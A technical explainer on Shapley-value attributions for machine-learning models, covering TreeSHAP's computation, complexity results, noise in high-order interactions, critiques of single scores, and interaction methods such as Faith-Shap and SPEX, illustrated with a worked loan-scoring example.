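Decision trees are the best-known example of a model whose structure helps. Each node of a tree tests one variable and sends the case left or right, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An *ensemble* combines many trees, often by adding their outputs. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and others published in 2020, calculates Shapley values for such models in polynomial time, so the time grows as a fixed power of the model's size rather than exponentially.

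The most popular version of TreeSHAP removes a variable by following both branches wherever the tree tests it and weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went that way. Each leaf then adds a product to v(S), with one factor for each variable on the path to that leaf. Because the factors are separate, the algorithm can total the contributions of all sets of a given size without listing the sets. Its running time for each tree is proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the tree's depth.

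Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, have since removed the dependence on depth, at least in practice. They calculate a variable's expected contribution when every other variable is present with probability p, then average it over all values of p from 0 to 1, which gives the Shapley value. For a tree, the expected contribution is a polynomial in p of fairly low degree, so eight well-chosen values of p are enough to calculate the average to within a computer's rounding error. On 12 benchmark models, their program ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. It has replaced TreeSHAP in the code of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles.

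Interactions have also become faster to compute. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm for Shapley-style interactions of any order in trees. Its running time grows with the number of possible sets of the chosen order among all the model's variables. But a set can have a non-zero interaction in a tree only if all its members lie on one path from the root to a leaf. Wettenstein and colleagues worked along these paths and calculated higher-order interactions up to 1,200 times faster.

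Making set attributions easier to compute does not shorten the list of them. Consider a tree with one leaf worth 1,024 points, reached only by applicants who meet ten conditions, each on a different variable. All other leaves are worth 0, and half the training cases that reach each test pass it. We want to explain the score of an applicant who meets all ten conditions. Under TreeSHAP's convention, the baseline is 1 point, and each variable we add to S doubles the expected score. The Möbius coefficient of every nonempty set of the ten variables is therefore exactly 1. The list has 1,023 entries, and each additional condition would roughly double its length.

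The number of non-zero coefficients depends heavily on how the analyst removes variables. If the baseline is an applicant who fails all ten conditions, the same leaf has only one non-zero coefficient, which belongs to the set of all ten variables and equals 1,024. The earlier list, for the same tree and applicant, is about a thousand times as long. Part of the length of an explanation like NSHAP's, which has 751 non-zero scores for one bike-rental prediction, may therefore come from this choice.

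### When no shortcut exists

Whether other models have a shortcut depends on the model and on the removal convention. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the variables are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as computing the model's average output. Half of the proof follows from the sum property, because the average equals the prediction minus the sum of the scores. The harder half recovers the scores from averages calculated under several different probabilities for the inputs.

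The computation is easy for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that sum the outputs of trees. It is *#P-hard* for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid activations (S-shaped functions that map any number to between 0 and 1). A #P-hard problem is at least as difficult as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any such problem.

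Logistic regression belongs to the second group, which is surprising because it is hardly more complicated than linear regression. It adds up weighted inputs in the same way and then converts the total into a probability. An analyst can avoid the difficulty by explaining the total instead, but the scores then don't apply to the probability that the applicant sees.

Conditional Shapley values, which average only over cases that match the known inputs, are harder to compute when the variables are not assumed to be independent. If the distribution is the dataset itself, computing them is #P-hard, even for a model that just outputs one of its inputs. TreeSHAP was meant to compute conditional values, but Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no correction to the algorithm could make it do so exactly in polynomial time (assuming, as usual, that #P-hard problems have no fast solution). The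 values it does compute depend on how the tree arranges its tests, so two trees that make identical predictions can receive different explanations.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can be easy to read and still have Shapley values that are hard to compute. The hard case is a list of alternatives, such as "approve if the applicant has low debt and a guarantor, or a steady income and a house, or …". When the variables are independent, computing Shapley values for such lists is #P-hard. Even if each alternative has at most two conditions and no condition counts against the applicant, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a small percentage error in every case. There is also no efficient way to decide in general which of two variables has the higher Shapley value. These results, too, depend on standard assumptions about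 complexity.

Sampling can still bring the absolute error for these models below, say, 0.01. That is accurate enough for a score of 0.3, but not for a score of 0.0001 or for ranking two variables whose scores are almost equal.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compare the three conventions in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. For decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that predict a number, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time with a baseline or with marginal averaging, and this holds for a much broader range of data distributions than TreeSHAP assumed. With conditional averaging over a dataset, computing them for these models is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. For tree ensembles that vote and report only the winning class, the computation is hard under all three conventions. It is also hard under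 all three for the neural networks they studied, even in simplified settings.

The loan example shows why voting might matter. The 60 points are a sum, so we can explain each part separately, but the approval depends on whether the sum passed a cut-off, and therefore on all the parts at once.

Computing Shapley values for a voting ensemble remains #P-hard even when every tree or linear model in it has a small, constant size, according to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025). Reducing the number of trees helps, since an ensemble of a few trees allows polynomial-time algorithms. But explaining an ensemble of just two linear classifiers is already intractable for every type of explanation the paper covers.

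Bassan and colleagues call a model computationally interpretable if a computer can produce its explanations efficiently. This definition is precise and useful, but it doesn't consider whether a person can understand the model. By this standard, a forest that adds up the outputs of 8,000 trees does well for Shapley values, while the readable list of loan rules does badly.

The hardness results also concern worst cases as models grow. They don't rule out explaining a particular neural network with 15 inputs, whose whole table has 32,768 rows.

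### Noise in the high-order terms

Even an analyst with the patience to compute every coefficient may not be able to trust them. When v comes from averaging over sampled cases, each row has some error. A coefficient of order k adds and subtracts 2^k rows, and errors don't cancel just because some of the signs are negative. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², then, as *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) derives,

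Var m(S) = 2^|S| σ²

so the typical error is 2^(|S|/2) times σ. For a pair that is 2σ, for ten variables 32σ and for twenty 1,024σ.

Suppose we add 17 irrelevant variables to the loan model. The true list still has three non-zero entries. If each row has a typical error of 0.1 points, each of the 184,756 coefficients of order ten will typically be off by about 3 points. The coefficient for all 20 variables will typically be off by about 100 points, when the whole score is only 60. Checking the sum property won't reveal these errors, because the coefficients still add up exactly to the measured values of v. To estimate a coefficient of order ten as precisely as that of a single variable, we would need 512 times as many samples in every row.

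The formula assumes independent errors. With a single baseline and a deterministic model, there is no sampling error. If an analyst averages over the same background cases in every row, many of the errors cancel. For example, if two variables don't interact in the model, their pair has a coefficient of exactly 0 for each background case, so the average is also 0.

Bordt and von Luxburg tested how well interactions of increasing order can be estimated from samples. They used functions that look like chessboards in several dimensions, with output 0 on one colour and 1 on the other, so the only true interaction involves all the dimensions. They made their estimates from between 100 and a million samples. With three dimensions, they could measure the interaction precisely. With seven, they could reliably detect it, but measuring it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples. Too few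 samples also produced spurious interactions of lower order.

The same problem appeared with a classifier trained on real commuting data. With 500 samples per row, the estimates included interactions of order four and five that partly vanished at 5,000. The coefficients of single variables were already accurate at 500 samples, but many of the small high-order coefficients were still imprecise at 5,000.

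Small changes to the input can have a similar effect in neural networks. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports that when random noise was added to the inputs, the variance of the interactions rose roughly exponentially with their order. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) also found that low-order interactions were more stable, but the high-order ones were stronger, and the typical ratio of noise to signal was about the same at every order. A large high-order coefficient may therefore be no less reliable, relative to its size, than a large low-order one. This helps little when most of the true coefficients are 0, because those coefficients have no signal to compare the noise with.

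Shapley values largely avoid this problem because they average marginal contributions, so independent errors in the rows tend to cancel. Under the assumptions that give a coefficient of order twenty a variance of about a million σ², a Shapley value has a variance of at most 2σ².

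## What is lost when each variable gets a single score?

The averaging that makes Shapley values stable also combines things that a reader may want to keep apart. A variable's score contains its own effect and a share of every interaction it takes part in. In terms of the Möbius coefficients,

φ(i) = Σ m(S) / |S|

where the sum runs over every set S that contains i. Each interaction is therefore split equally among its members.

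This follows from the properties that single out Shapley's formula. We can write any value function as a sum of simple games, one for each set S of variables, where each game is worth m(S) if every member of S is present and zero otherwise. The variables outside S never change the game's value, so they score zero. The members of S are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and those scores add up to m(S). Each member therefore gets m(S)/|S|. Because the scores for a sum of games are the sums of the scores, a variable's total score is the sum of its shares from all the sets that contain it.

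In the loan example, steady income gets its own 10 points and a third of the 30 points for having all three, which makes 20. Low debt and the guarantor each get half of the 20 points for having both and a third of the 30, which also makes 20.

The lender with a flat 20 points per fact would produce these scores, and so would a lender that gave 60 points for all three facts together and nothing for fewer. If an applicant with all three lost her guarantor, she would lose 20 points with the flat lender, 50 with ours and 60 with the all-or-nothing lender.

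For our lender, adding up the SHAP scores of the variables that are present works only at the two ends of the table, with no variables or all of them. Adding the scores is a natural way to read them because SHAP stands for "SHapley Additive exPlanations".

| Variables present | True v(S) | Sum of scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (steady income) | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| B (low debt) | 0 | 20 | +20 |
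| C (guarantor) | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| A, B | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| A, C | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| B, C | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| A, B, C | 60 | 60 | 0 |

For d variables, d scores replace 2^d − 1 numbers, so games with identical scores can still differ in 2^d − 1 − d independent ways. That is 4 ways for three variables and 1,048,555 for twenty.

### Products and duplicates

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case of equal sharing, in which a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average 0. If one input is unknown, the expected output is 0, whatever the others are. The only non-zero Möbius coefficient therefore belongs to the full set, and each of the d variables scores f(x)/d even when their values differ. For example, inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1 multiply to 1, so each scores a third.

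Dividing the credit this way makes some sense, since replacing any of the three inputs with its average would reduce the output to 0. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know which input to change. Adding 1 to the input of 10 raises the output from 1 to 1.1, while adding 1 to the input of 0.1 raises it to 11.

Equal sharing depends on an axiom that the scores for a sum of games must equal the sums of the scores for the individual games. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called this axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The axiom is natural for models that are sums, but it is harder to see why it should govern the explanation of a product.

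Their other example uses a duplicated variable and conditional averaging. Suppose our lender gets the applicant's debt status from two credit bureaus that always agree. One report gives the same information as both, so v(S) is the same whether S contains one or both. If "yes" answers are rare and the three underlying facts are independent, conditional averaging gives nearly the same values as the loan table, and the Shapley values are as follows.

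| | One debt report | Two identical debt reports |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 20 | 22.5 |
| Guarantor | 20 | 25.8 |
| Low debt | 20 | 5.8 each, 11.7 together |

The lender's decisions haven't changed, but debt, which had an equal share of the credit, now has by far the smallest. Kumar and colleagues point out that in a fairness audit, if another variable perfectly matches a sensitive one, two auditors who disagree about whether to count both will report different numbers for the same model.

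Causal knowledge can sometimes determine which of two redundant variables should get the score. Frye and colleagues proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a redundant copy scores zero if it is an effect of the original. That wouldn't help with the two credit reports, because neither causes the other.

With marginal averaging, a copy that the model does not use scores zero and does not change the other scores. But if the model uses both copies, the analyst must run it on impossible applicants whose two reports disagree. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones SHAP generates, which made the explanations look fair.

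*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of strongly correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which is roughly that models can fit the data equally well and still differ in which variables matter. So correlation may remain a problem even with a better way to calculate the scores.

### Measuring what the scores leave out

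Interactions can also cancel a variable's own effect. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes a university that admits women to one department and men to the other. Its model is f = g + d − 2gd, where g is 1 for women and −1 for men, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. The university admits anyone with a positive score. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0, so the university rejects her, although it would have admitted a man. If both variables average 0 and are independent, being a woman adds 1 to her score and applying to department 1 adds another 1, but their interaction subtracts 2. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two variables, which cancels each variable's own effect and gives gender a value of 0.

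Shapley residuals are meant to help readers spot such cases. To construct them, we place the subsets of variables at the corners of a d-dimensional cube, where d is the number of variables. Each edge links a subset to the same subset with one more variable added, and its value is that variable's marginal contribution. In the loan example, the cube has twelve edges, and the four for steady income have the values 10, 10, 10 and 40.

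We now keep the numbers on income's four edges and set the other eight to 0. If income didn't interact with any other variable, its four numbers would be equal, and some game would have exactly these marginal contributions. Since they aren't equal, no such game exists, so we use least squares to find the closest one. Stern and Tettenhorst proved in 2019 that this game's value for the full set is income's Shapley value, which is 20 here. The residual is what remains on the twelve edges after we subtract this game's marginal contributions. A variable's residual is zero if and only if the variable has no interactions, so all the residuals are zero if and only if the original game is additive.

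In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues divide the length of the residual (the square root of its sum of squares) by the length of the original list of contributions. For the loan, this ratio is about 0.44 for steady income and 0.55 for both low debt and the guarantor. All three scores of 20 therefore need a warning, though the one for income can be slightly milder.

Residuals can also show which variables interact. The models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both output 3 when every input is 1, and if the inputs are independent with an average of 0, every variable scores 1 in both. In the second model, however, x₂ and x₃ each have a non-zero residual, while x₁ and the pair {x₂, x₃} each have a residual of zero, so x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

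With conditional averaging, correlation in the data can produce a residual even if the model is just a weighted sum, so a large one doesn't necessarily mean the model combines the variables in a complicated way.

In one experiment, a small decision tree used the amount of light and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. Its average predicted probability of occupancy was 0.24, but it gave 0.01 for a case at hour 10 with a light reading of 320. Learning this light reading raises the expected probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is already known. The Shapley value for light is the average of these two changes, −0.04, which makes light look almost irrelevant. Light had high residuals for cases like this one.

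Reporting only the lengths of the residuals adds at most one number per variable, so the explanation is still incomplete. Computing residuals also requires the value of v for every set of variables, which limited the method to about 20 or 30 variables. Kumar and colleagues hadn't tested whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warned that readers might misinterpret them as they do Shapley values.

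### Irrelevant variables with high scores

For example, an alarm might sound only when its power is on and exactly one of its three sensors is off. When the power and all three sensors are on, the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings guarantee this silence, with or without power.

This four-variable function comes from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), with names added to the variables. Huang and Marques-Silva call a variable relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a set of values that guarantees the output but would not if any value were removed. The three sensors form the only such set here, so power is irrelevant. But if all 16 combinations are equally likely, each sensor has a Shapley value of about −0.12 and power has +0.17, the largest of the four. They prove that functions with this problem exist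 for every number of variables from four upwards.

Power's score is calculated correctly. When we don't know all the sensor readings, learning that the power is on makes the alarm more likely to sound, and the Shapley value averages such changes. But the score will mislead someone who asks why the alarm is silent.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, need only two variables. One version of their model has these outputs:

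| First variable | Second variable | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the last row. The first variable alone guarantees the output of 1, so the second is irrelevant. The average output is 0, and it rises to 1 if we know the first variable, to 2 if we know the second, and to 1 if we know both. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. Splitting this equally between the variables gives the first a score of 1 − 1 = 0 and the irrelevant second a score of 2 − 1 = 1. Létoffé and colleagues extend the example to smooth models with continuous inputs, so the problem isn't limited to yes-or-no classifiers.

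Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four variables. In 61.7% of them, at least one input had an irrelevant variable with a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. That figure overstates how common the problem is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. They found 105,184 cases among about a million combinations of function and input, so at most about one combination in ten was affected. For decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets, the share of inputs with this problem ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. All these figures assume that every combination of values is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

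This result is partly due to the choice of value function. In the two-variable example, suppose we use the second row as the baseline instead of averaging. The second variable is the same in the baseline and the input, so it scores 0, and the first variable scores −2. But with the first row as the baseline, the scores are 2 and 4, so the irrelevant variable still gets the higher score.

Létoffé and colleagues cite several papers that propose corrected scores. One possible correction follows almost directly from the definition of relevance. Let v(S) be 1 if the values in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant variable never changes v, so it scores zero, and every relevant variable gets a positive score. For the silent alarm, each sensor gets a third and power gets zero. For loan approval at 20 points, low debt and the guarantor each get a half and income gets zero.

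This corrects the ranking but still loses information about how the variables interact. A lender that required either low debt or a guarantor, rather than both, would also produce scores of a half, a half and zero. The repaired scores can also be harder to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for some logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a variable is relevant is NP-complete. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can give zero to exactly the irrelevant variables of these circuits.

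### Predicting the effect of a change

Some information is lost even without interactions between variables. Kumar and colleagues' 2020 paper gives an example with a single variable, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and because the average output is 0, x gets a Shapley value of 2. She might take the positive score as a reason to raise x further, but any change in x would lower the output.

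Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers any method that has both the sum property and a property they call linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

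Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one variable, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a credit score. She sees only the attributions and applies a rule such as "a positive score means that more income helps". We measure how often the rule is right in the worst case among models where income helps, and in the worst case among models where income hurts. By the theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 1. A coin toss already reaches that limit, since it is right half the time for both kinds of model.

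The theorem has these assumptions:

- The variable is continuous, and its range extends beyond the small changes the user is asking about.
- The baseline distribution gives some weight to values just outside that neighbourhood. For SHAP, one suitable case in the data is enough.
- The class of models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this.

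The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. Suppose a model uses only an applicant's income. Income's score must then equal the model's output for her minus its average output over the baseline. We can give the score any value by changing the model's outputs only at incomes further from hers. A model whose output rises with income near hers can therefore have exactly the same attribution as one whose output falls there.

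A longer explanation of the same type wouldn't help, because with only one variable, this score is the full list of set attributions. Another method with the same two properties wouldn't help either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any summary gives some different models the same description. They object that these models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. For example, they cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome, which doesn't follow in general.

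The theorem is about worst cases, so we can't use it to estimate how often the scores mislead people in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated that, for a simple family of one-variable models, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time on average. In experiments from 2022, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and detecting whether the model was sensitive to a variable. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were about as good as guessing.

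Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide what they want to know and then query the model directly. A loan applicant who wonders whether more income would help can have the lender run the model with several higher incomes, which answers her question in a few queries.

### When a single score is enough

Shapley values are still correct as summaries. Steady income does add 20 points to the loan score on average over the six orders. This average can help readers find variables that deserve a closer look, as long as they don't use it to predict what will happen if something changes. But Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready to use.

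For an additive model, the scores preserve all the information in v. If the model is a weighted sum of independent variables, each variable's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Adding the scores for any subset then gives v for that subset exactly.

Models that are nearly additive lose little. The identity at the start of this section gives a bound: for any subset, the sum of the scores differs from v by at most

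Σ |m(S)| (|S| − 1) / |S|

where the sum runs over sets with two or more members. For the loan, the bound is 20 × ½ + 30 × ⅔ = 30 points, which is exactly the error for an applicant with steady income and low debt. If the two interactions were worth 2 and 3 points instead of 20 and 30, the error could never exceed 3 points. The bound is less useful when a model has many small interactions, because their sizes add up even if their effects mostly cancel.

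Calculating the bound takes the full list of coefficients, but an analyst can make a rough check with two values of v per variable by comparing what the variable adds when it comes first with what it adds when it comes last. In an additive game, both numbers equal the variable's score. For the loan, they are 10 and 40 for steady income, and 0 and 50 for each of low debt and the guarantor, so the scores of 20 conceal interactions. With 20 variables, the check takes about 40 values of v instead of a million. A variable whose two numbers differ must have interactions, but one whose numbers match may have them too, since positive and negative interactions can cancel.

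## Can a few interactions stand in for all the subsets?

An analyst who finds that single scores conceal interactions can add attributions for some sets of variables. One common assumption for choosing them is that interactions have *low order*, so small sets of variables are enough. Another is that interactions are *sparse*, so only a few coefficients matter, whatever their order. In the loan example, sparsity holds but low order doesn't, because the largest Möbius coefficient belongs to the set of all three variables.

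### Keeping only the small sets

The simplest way to use the low-order assumption is to drop all terms above some order k from the Möbius list. With k = 2, the loan list becomes "steady income 10, low debt with guarantor 20". These terms add up to the correct total for every applicant who lacks at least one of the three facts. For the applicant who has all three, they add up to 30, which leaves 30 of her 60 points unexplained.

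Several indices restore the sum property by passing the higher-order interactions down to smaller sets:

- *n-Shapley values*, which Bordt and von Luxburg introduced, begin with the largest sets allowed and average each set's joint effect over the orders in which the other variables could arrive. Steady income and low debt have a joint effect of 0 without a guarantor and 30 with one, so the pair gets 15. Income's own score is then its Shapley value of 20 minus half of its two pair scores, which makes 5.
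- The *Shapley-Taylor index* (2020) keeps the Möbius coefficients below order k. It divides each higher-order interaction equally among the sets of order k inside it, so each pair gets 10 of the 30 points.
- *Faith-Shap* (2023) treats the problem as curve fitting. It chooses the scores whose sums come closest to v over all the subsets, with an exact match for the empty set and the full set.

| | Möbius list cut at order two | n-Shapley and Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
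|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Low debt | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Guarantor | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Income, low debt | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Income, guarantor | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Low debt, guarantor | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| **Total** | **30** | **60** | **60** |
| Largest error in any row of v | 30 | 5 | 10 |

n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap agree here only because there are so few variables. If four variables interact, n-Shapley values give each pair a third of the interaction and Faith-Shap gives it three tenths.

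The pair scores are more accurate than the single scores, which were wrong by up to 30 points. But low debt now has an entry of −5, although it never lowers anyone's score with this lender. Stopping at pairs also gives a list with six non-zero entries that is slightly wrong almost everywhere, while the full Möbius list has only three and is exact.

The side effects get worse as the order of the interaction increases. Suppose a lender gives 60 points to applicants who meet all 20 of its conditions and nothing to anyone else. With n = 2, each of the 190 pairs gets about 3.2 points and each single condition gets −27. The rule fits in one sentence, but in its explanation the pairs add up to 600 points and the single conditions to −540.

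The three indices disagree only if the model has interactions that the low-order assumption rules out. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of functions of at most n variables each, all three indices of order n recover those functions exactly. This holds with marginal averaging, and with conditional averaging if the variables are independent.

Whether a few interactions can stand in for all the subsets depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average order of the interactions in four types of classifier, giving larger coefficients more weight. (For the loan applicant, this average would be 2.3.) It varied a lot between classifiers and datasets. A random forest that predicted income relied on interactions of very high order, and so did *nearest-neighbour* classifiers, which copy the answer from the most similar past cases. The nearest-neighbour classifiers were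 often less accurate than models with no interactions at all, so high-order interactions don't guarantee better accuracy. These classifiers can also be explained fairly easily by showing the similar cases instead.

### Fitting a simpler game

The low-order assumption is safer as a computational aid. A game is *k-additive* if it has no interactions above order k. With 20 variables, a 2-additive game has only 210 free numbers.

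In *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026) run the model on a sample of subsets, fit a k-additive game to the results and read off its Shapley values. The fit weights some subsets more than others. They prove that with the right weights and k up to 3, a fit to all the subsets gives the original game's exact Shapley values, even if that game is far from k-additive. We can check this with the Faith-Shap scores above, which are a 2-additive fit to the loan table. Steady income gets its own 5 points plus half of each of its two pair scores of 15, which makes 20. Low debt gets its own −5 plus half of 15 and half of 35, which also makes 20.

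So the method doesn't require real models to have only low-order interactions, although a poor fit makes the estimates less accurate when the sample is small. Pelegrina and colleagues defend the assumption of low-order interactions for local explanations, where they say Bordt and von Luxburg showed that higher-order interactions "barely exist". The random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifiers are clear exceptions.

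The method discards the interactions once it has computed the Shapley values, so the reader again gets only one score per variable, without the information that such scores leave out.

### How SPEX searches for large coefficients

A sparse explanation can include sets of many variables, but nobody knows in advance which coefficients are large. Checking them all would again mean computing 2^d coefficients.

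Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, address this question for large language models. The variables are the words or sentences of an input, and the analyst removes one by replacing it with a placeholder. In one of their examples, the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX (Spectral Explainer) identifies the interaction between them.

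SPEX works with Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. A Möbius term counts only when every member of its set is present. A Fourier term always counts, but its sign depends on whether the number of members present is even or odd. The coefficient of a set T is

F(T) = (1 / 2^d) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

where the sum runs over all subsets S. To get v(S) back, we add F(T) for every T that shares an even number of variables with S and subtract it for every other T. For low debt and a guarantor, the four loan rows that contain both or neither add up to 90, and the other four add up to 20. The coefficient is therefore (90 − 20) / 8 = 8.75.

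The Fourier basis is much less sensitive to noise. If the rows have independent errors with variance σ², a Fourier coefficient calculated from all of them has variance only σ² / 2^d, whereas the noise in Möbius coefficients grows with their order. Kang and colleagues say this is why the Möbius algorithm in *Learning to Understand*, by some of the same researchers, failed in practice.

SPEX starts its search by giving each variable a random string of b bits and making one mask for each of the 2^b possible strings. A variable is present in a mask if its string and the mask's string share a 1 in an odd number of positions. In the main experiments b is 8, which gives 256 masks.

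A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs produces 256 numbers. Each number is the sum of the coefficients of one bucket of sets, and the strings of a set's members determine which bucket it falls into. With 100 variables, each bucket holds about 5 × 10^27 sets. But if almost all the coefficients are close to 0, many buckets will contain only one large coefficient.

SPEX still has to identify the large coefficient's set. It runs the same masks again with some variables flipped, so that present variables become absent and vice versa. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the flipped variables. Suppose one bucket holds only the 8.75 from the loan. Flipping income leaves it at 8.75, while flipping either low debt or the guarantor changes it to −8.75, so the set must be low debt and the guarantor.

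Flipping one variable at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 variables, but SPEX needs only 55 because it flips carefully chosen groups. The groups come from a BCH code, a type of code used to correct errors in digital messages. Small coefficients in the same bucket can make some of the signs wrong, and the decoder treats these as transmission errors. With the settings in the paper, basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. SPEX therefore also assumes that the sets are fairly small, although it never has to go through all the sets of up to five variables.

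SPEX uses three independent assignments of strings. When it identifies a set in one bucket, it subtracts the set's coefficient from the buckets where that set falls. This may leave another bucket with a single large coefficient, which SPEX can then decode. It repeats these steps until it finds no more sets.

For 1,000 words, this takes 43,008 model calls (3 assignments × 256 masks × 56 runs, where one of the runs has no flips). That is very few compared with 2^1000, but a lot to explain one output. For inputs of up to 14 variables, SPEX nominally makes more calls than the full table has rows.

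### How well the recovered terms predict the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with a small sentiment classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HotpotQA questions require information from several sentences, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or adding. The researchers measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation predicts when variables are masked at random. An R² of 1 means the explanation predicts the output perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

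| Input | Terms in the SPEX explanation | R², SPEX | R², best single scores | R², single and pair scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 79 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
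| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible |

The pair scores in the last column come from Faith-Banzhaf, which is like Faith-Shap except that it gives every subset equal weight. Faith-Banzhaf slightly beat SPEX on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, but took too much computation for longer inputs. SHAP did very badly, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues don't find this surprising, since Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the full input, not to predict outputs for masked ones.

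Interactions help, especially for questions whose answers depend on several sentences, but an R² of 0.55 leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. Both the number of terms and R² fall as the reviews get longer, so the lists for long reviews may be short partly because SPEX missed some terms.

R² also gives very little weight to the input we want to explain. Random masks remove about half the variables, so for a 1,000-word input nearly every test keeps between 450 and 550 words. An explanation can predict those cases well and still be wrong about the full input. In the loan example, if we keep the constant and the four largest of the other Fourier coefficients, R² is 0.88, but the prediction for our applicant is 48.75 points instead of 60.

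The results on HotpotQA are closer to what a user would want to know. People labelled the sentences needed to answer each question in this dataset, and SPEX's top interactions matched those labels better than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf did. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction was exactly the three labelled sentences. This is encouraging, although the labels record what a person would need, not what the model used.

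Another test used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the people on the track. The Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, a remark that the reader hasn't stretched yet. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

### ProxySPEX and its successor

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model calls by assuming that interactions are also *hierarchical*, meaning that important sets tend to have important subsets. To test this, they ran SPEX on reviews and captioned images until R² exceeded 0.9. They then took the sets with the largest coefficients, dropped one variable at a time from each, and checked whether the resulting subset also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did more than 80% of the time.

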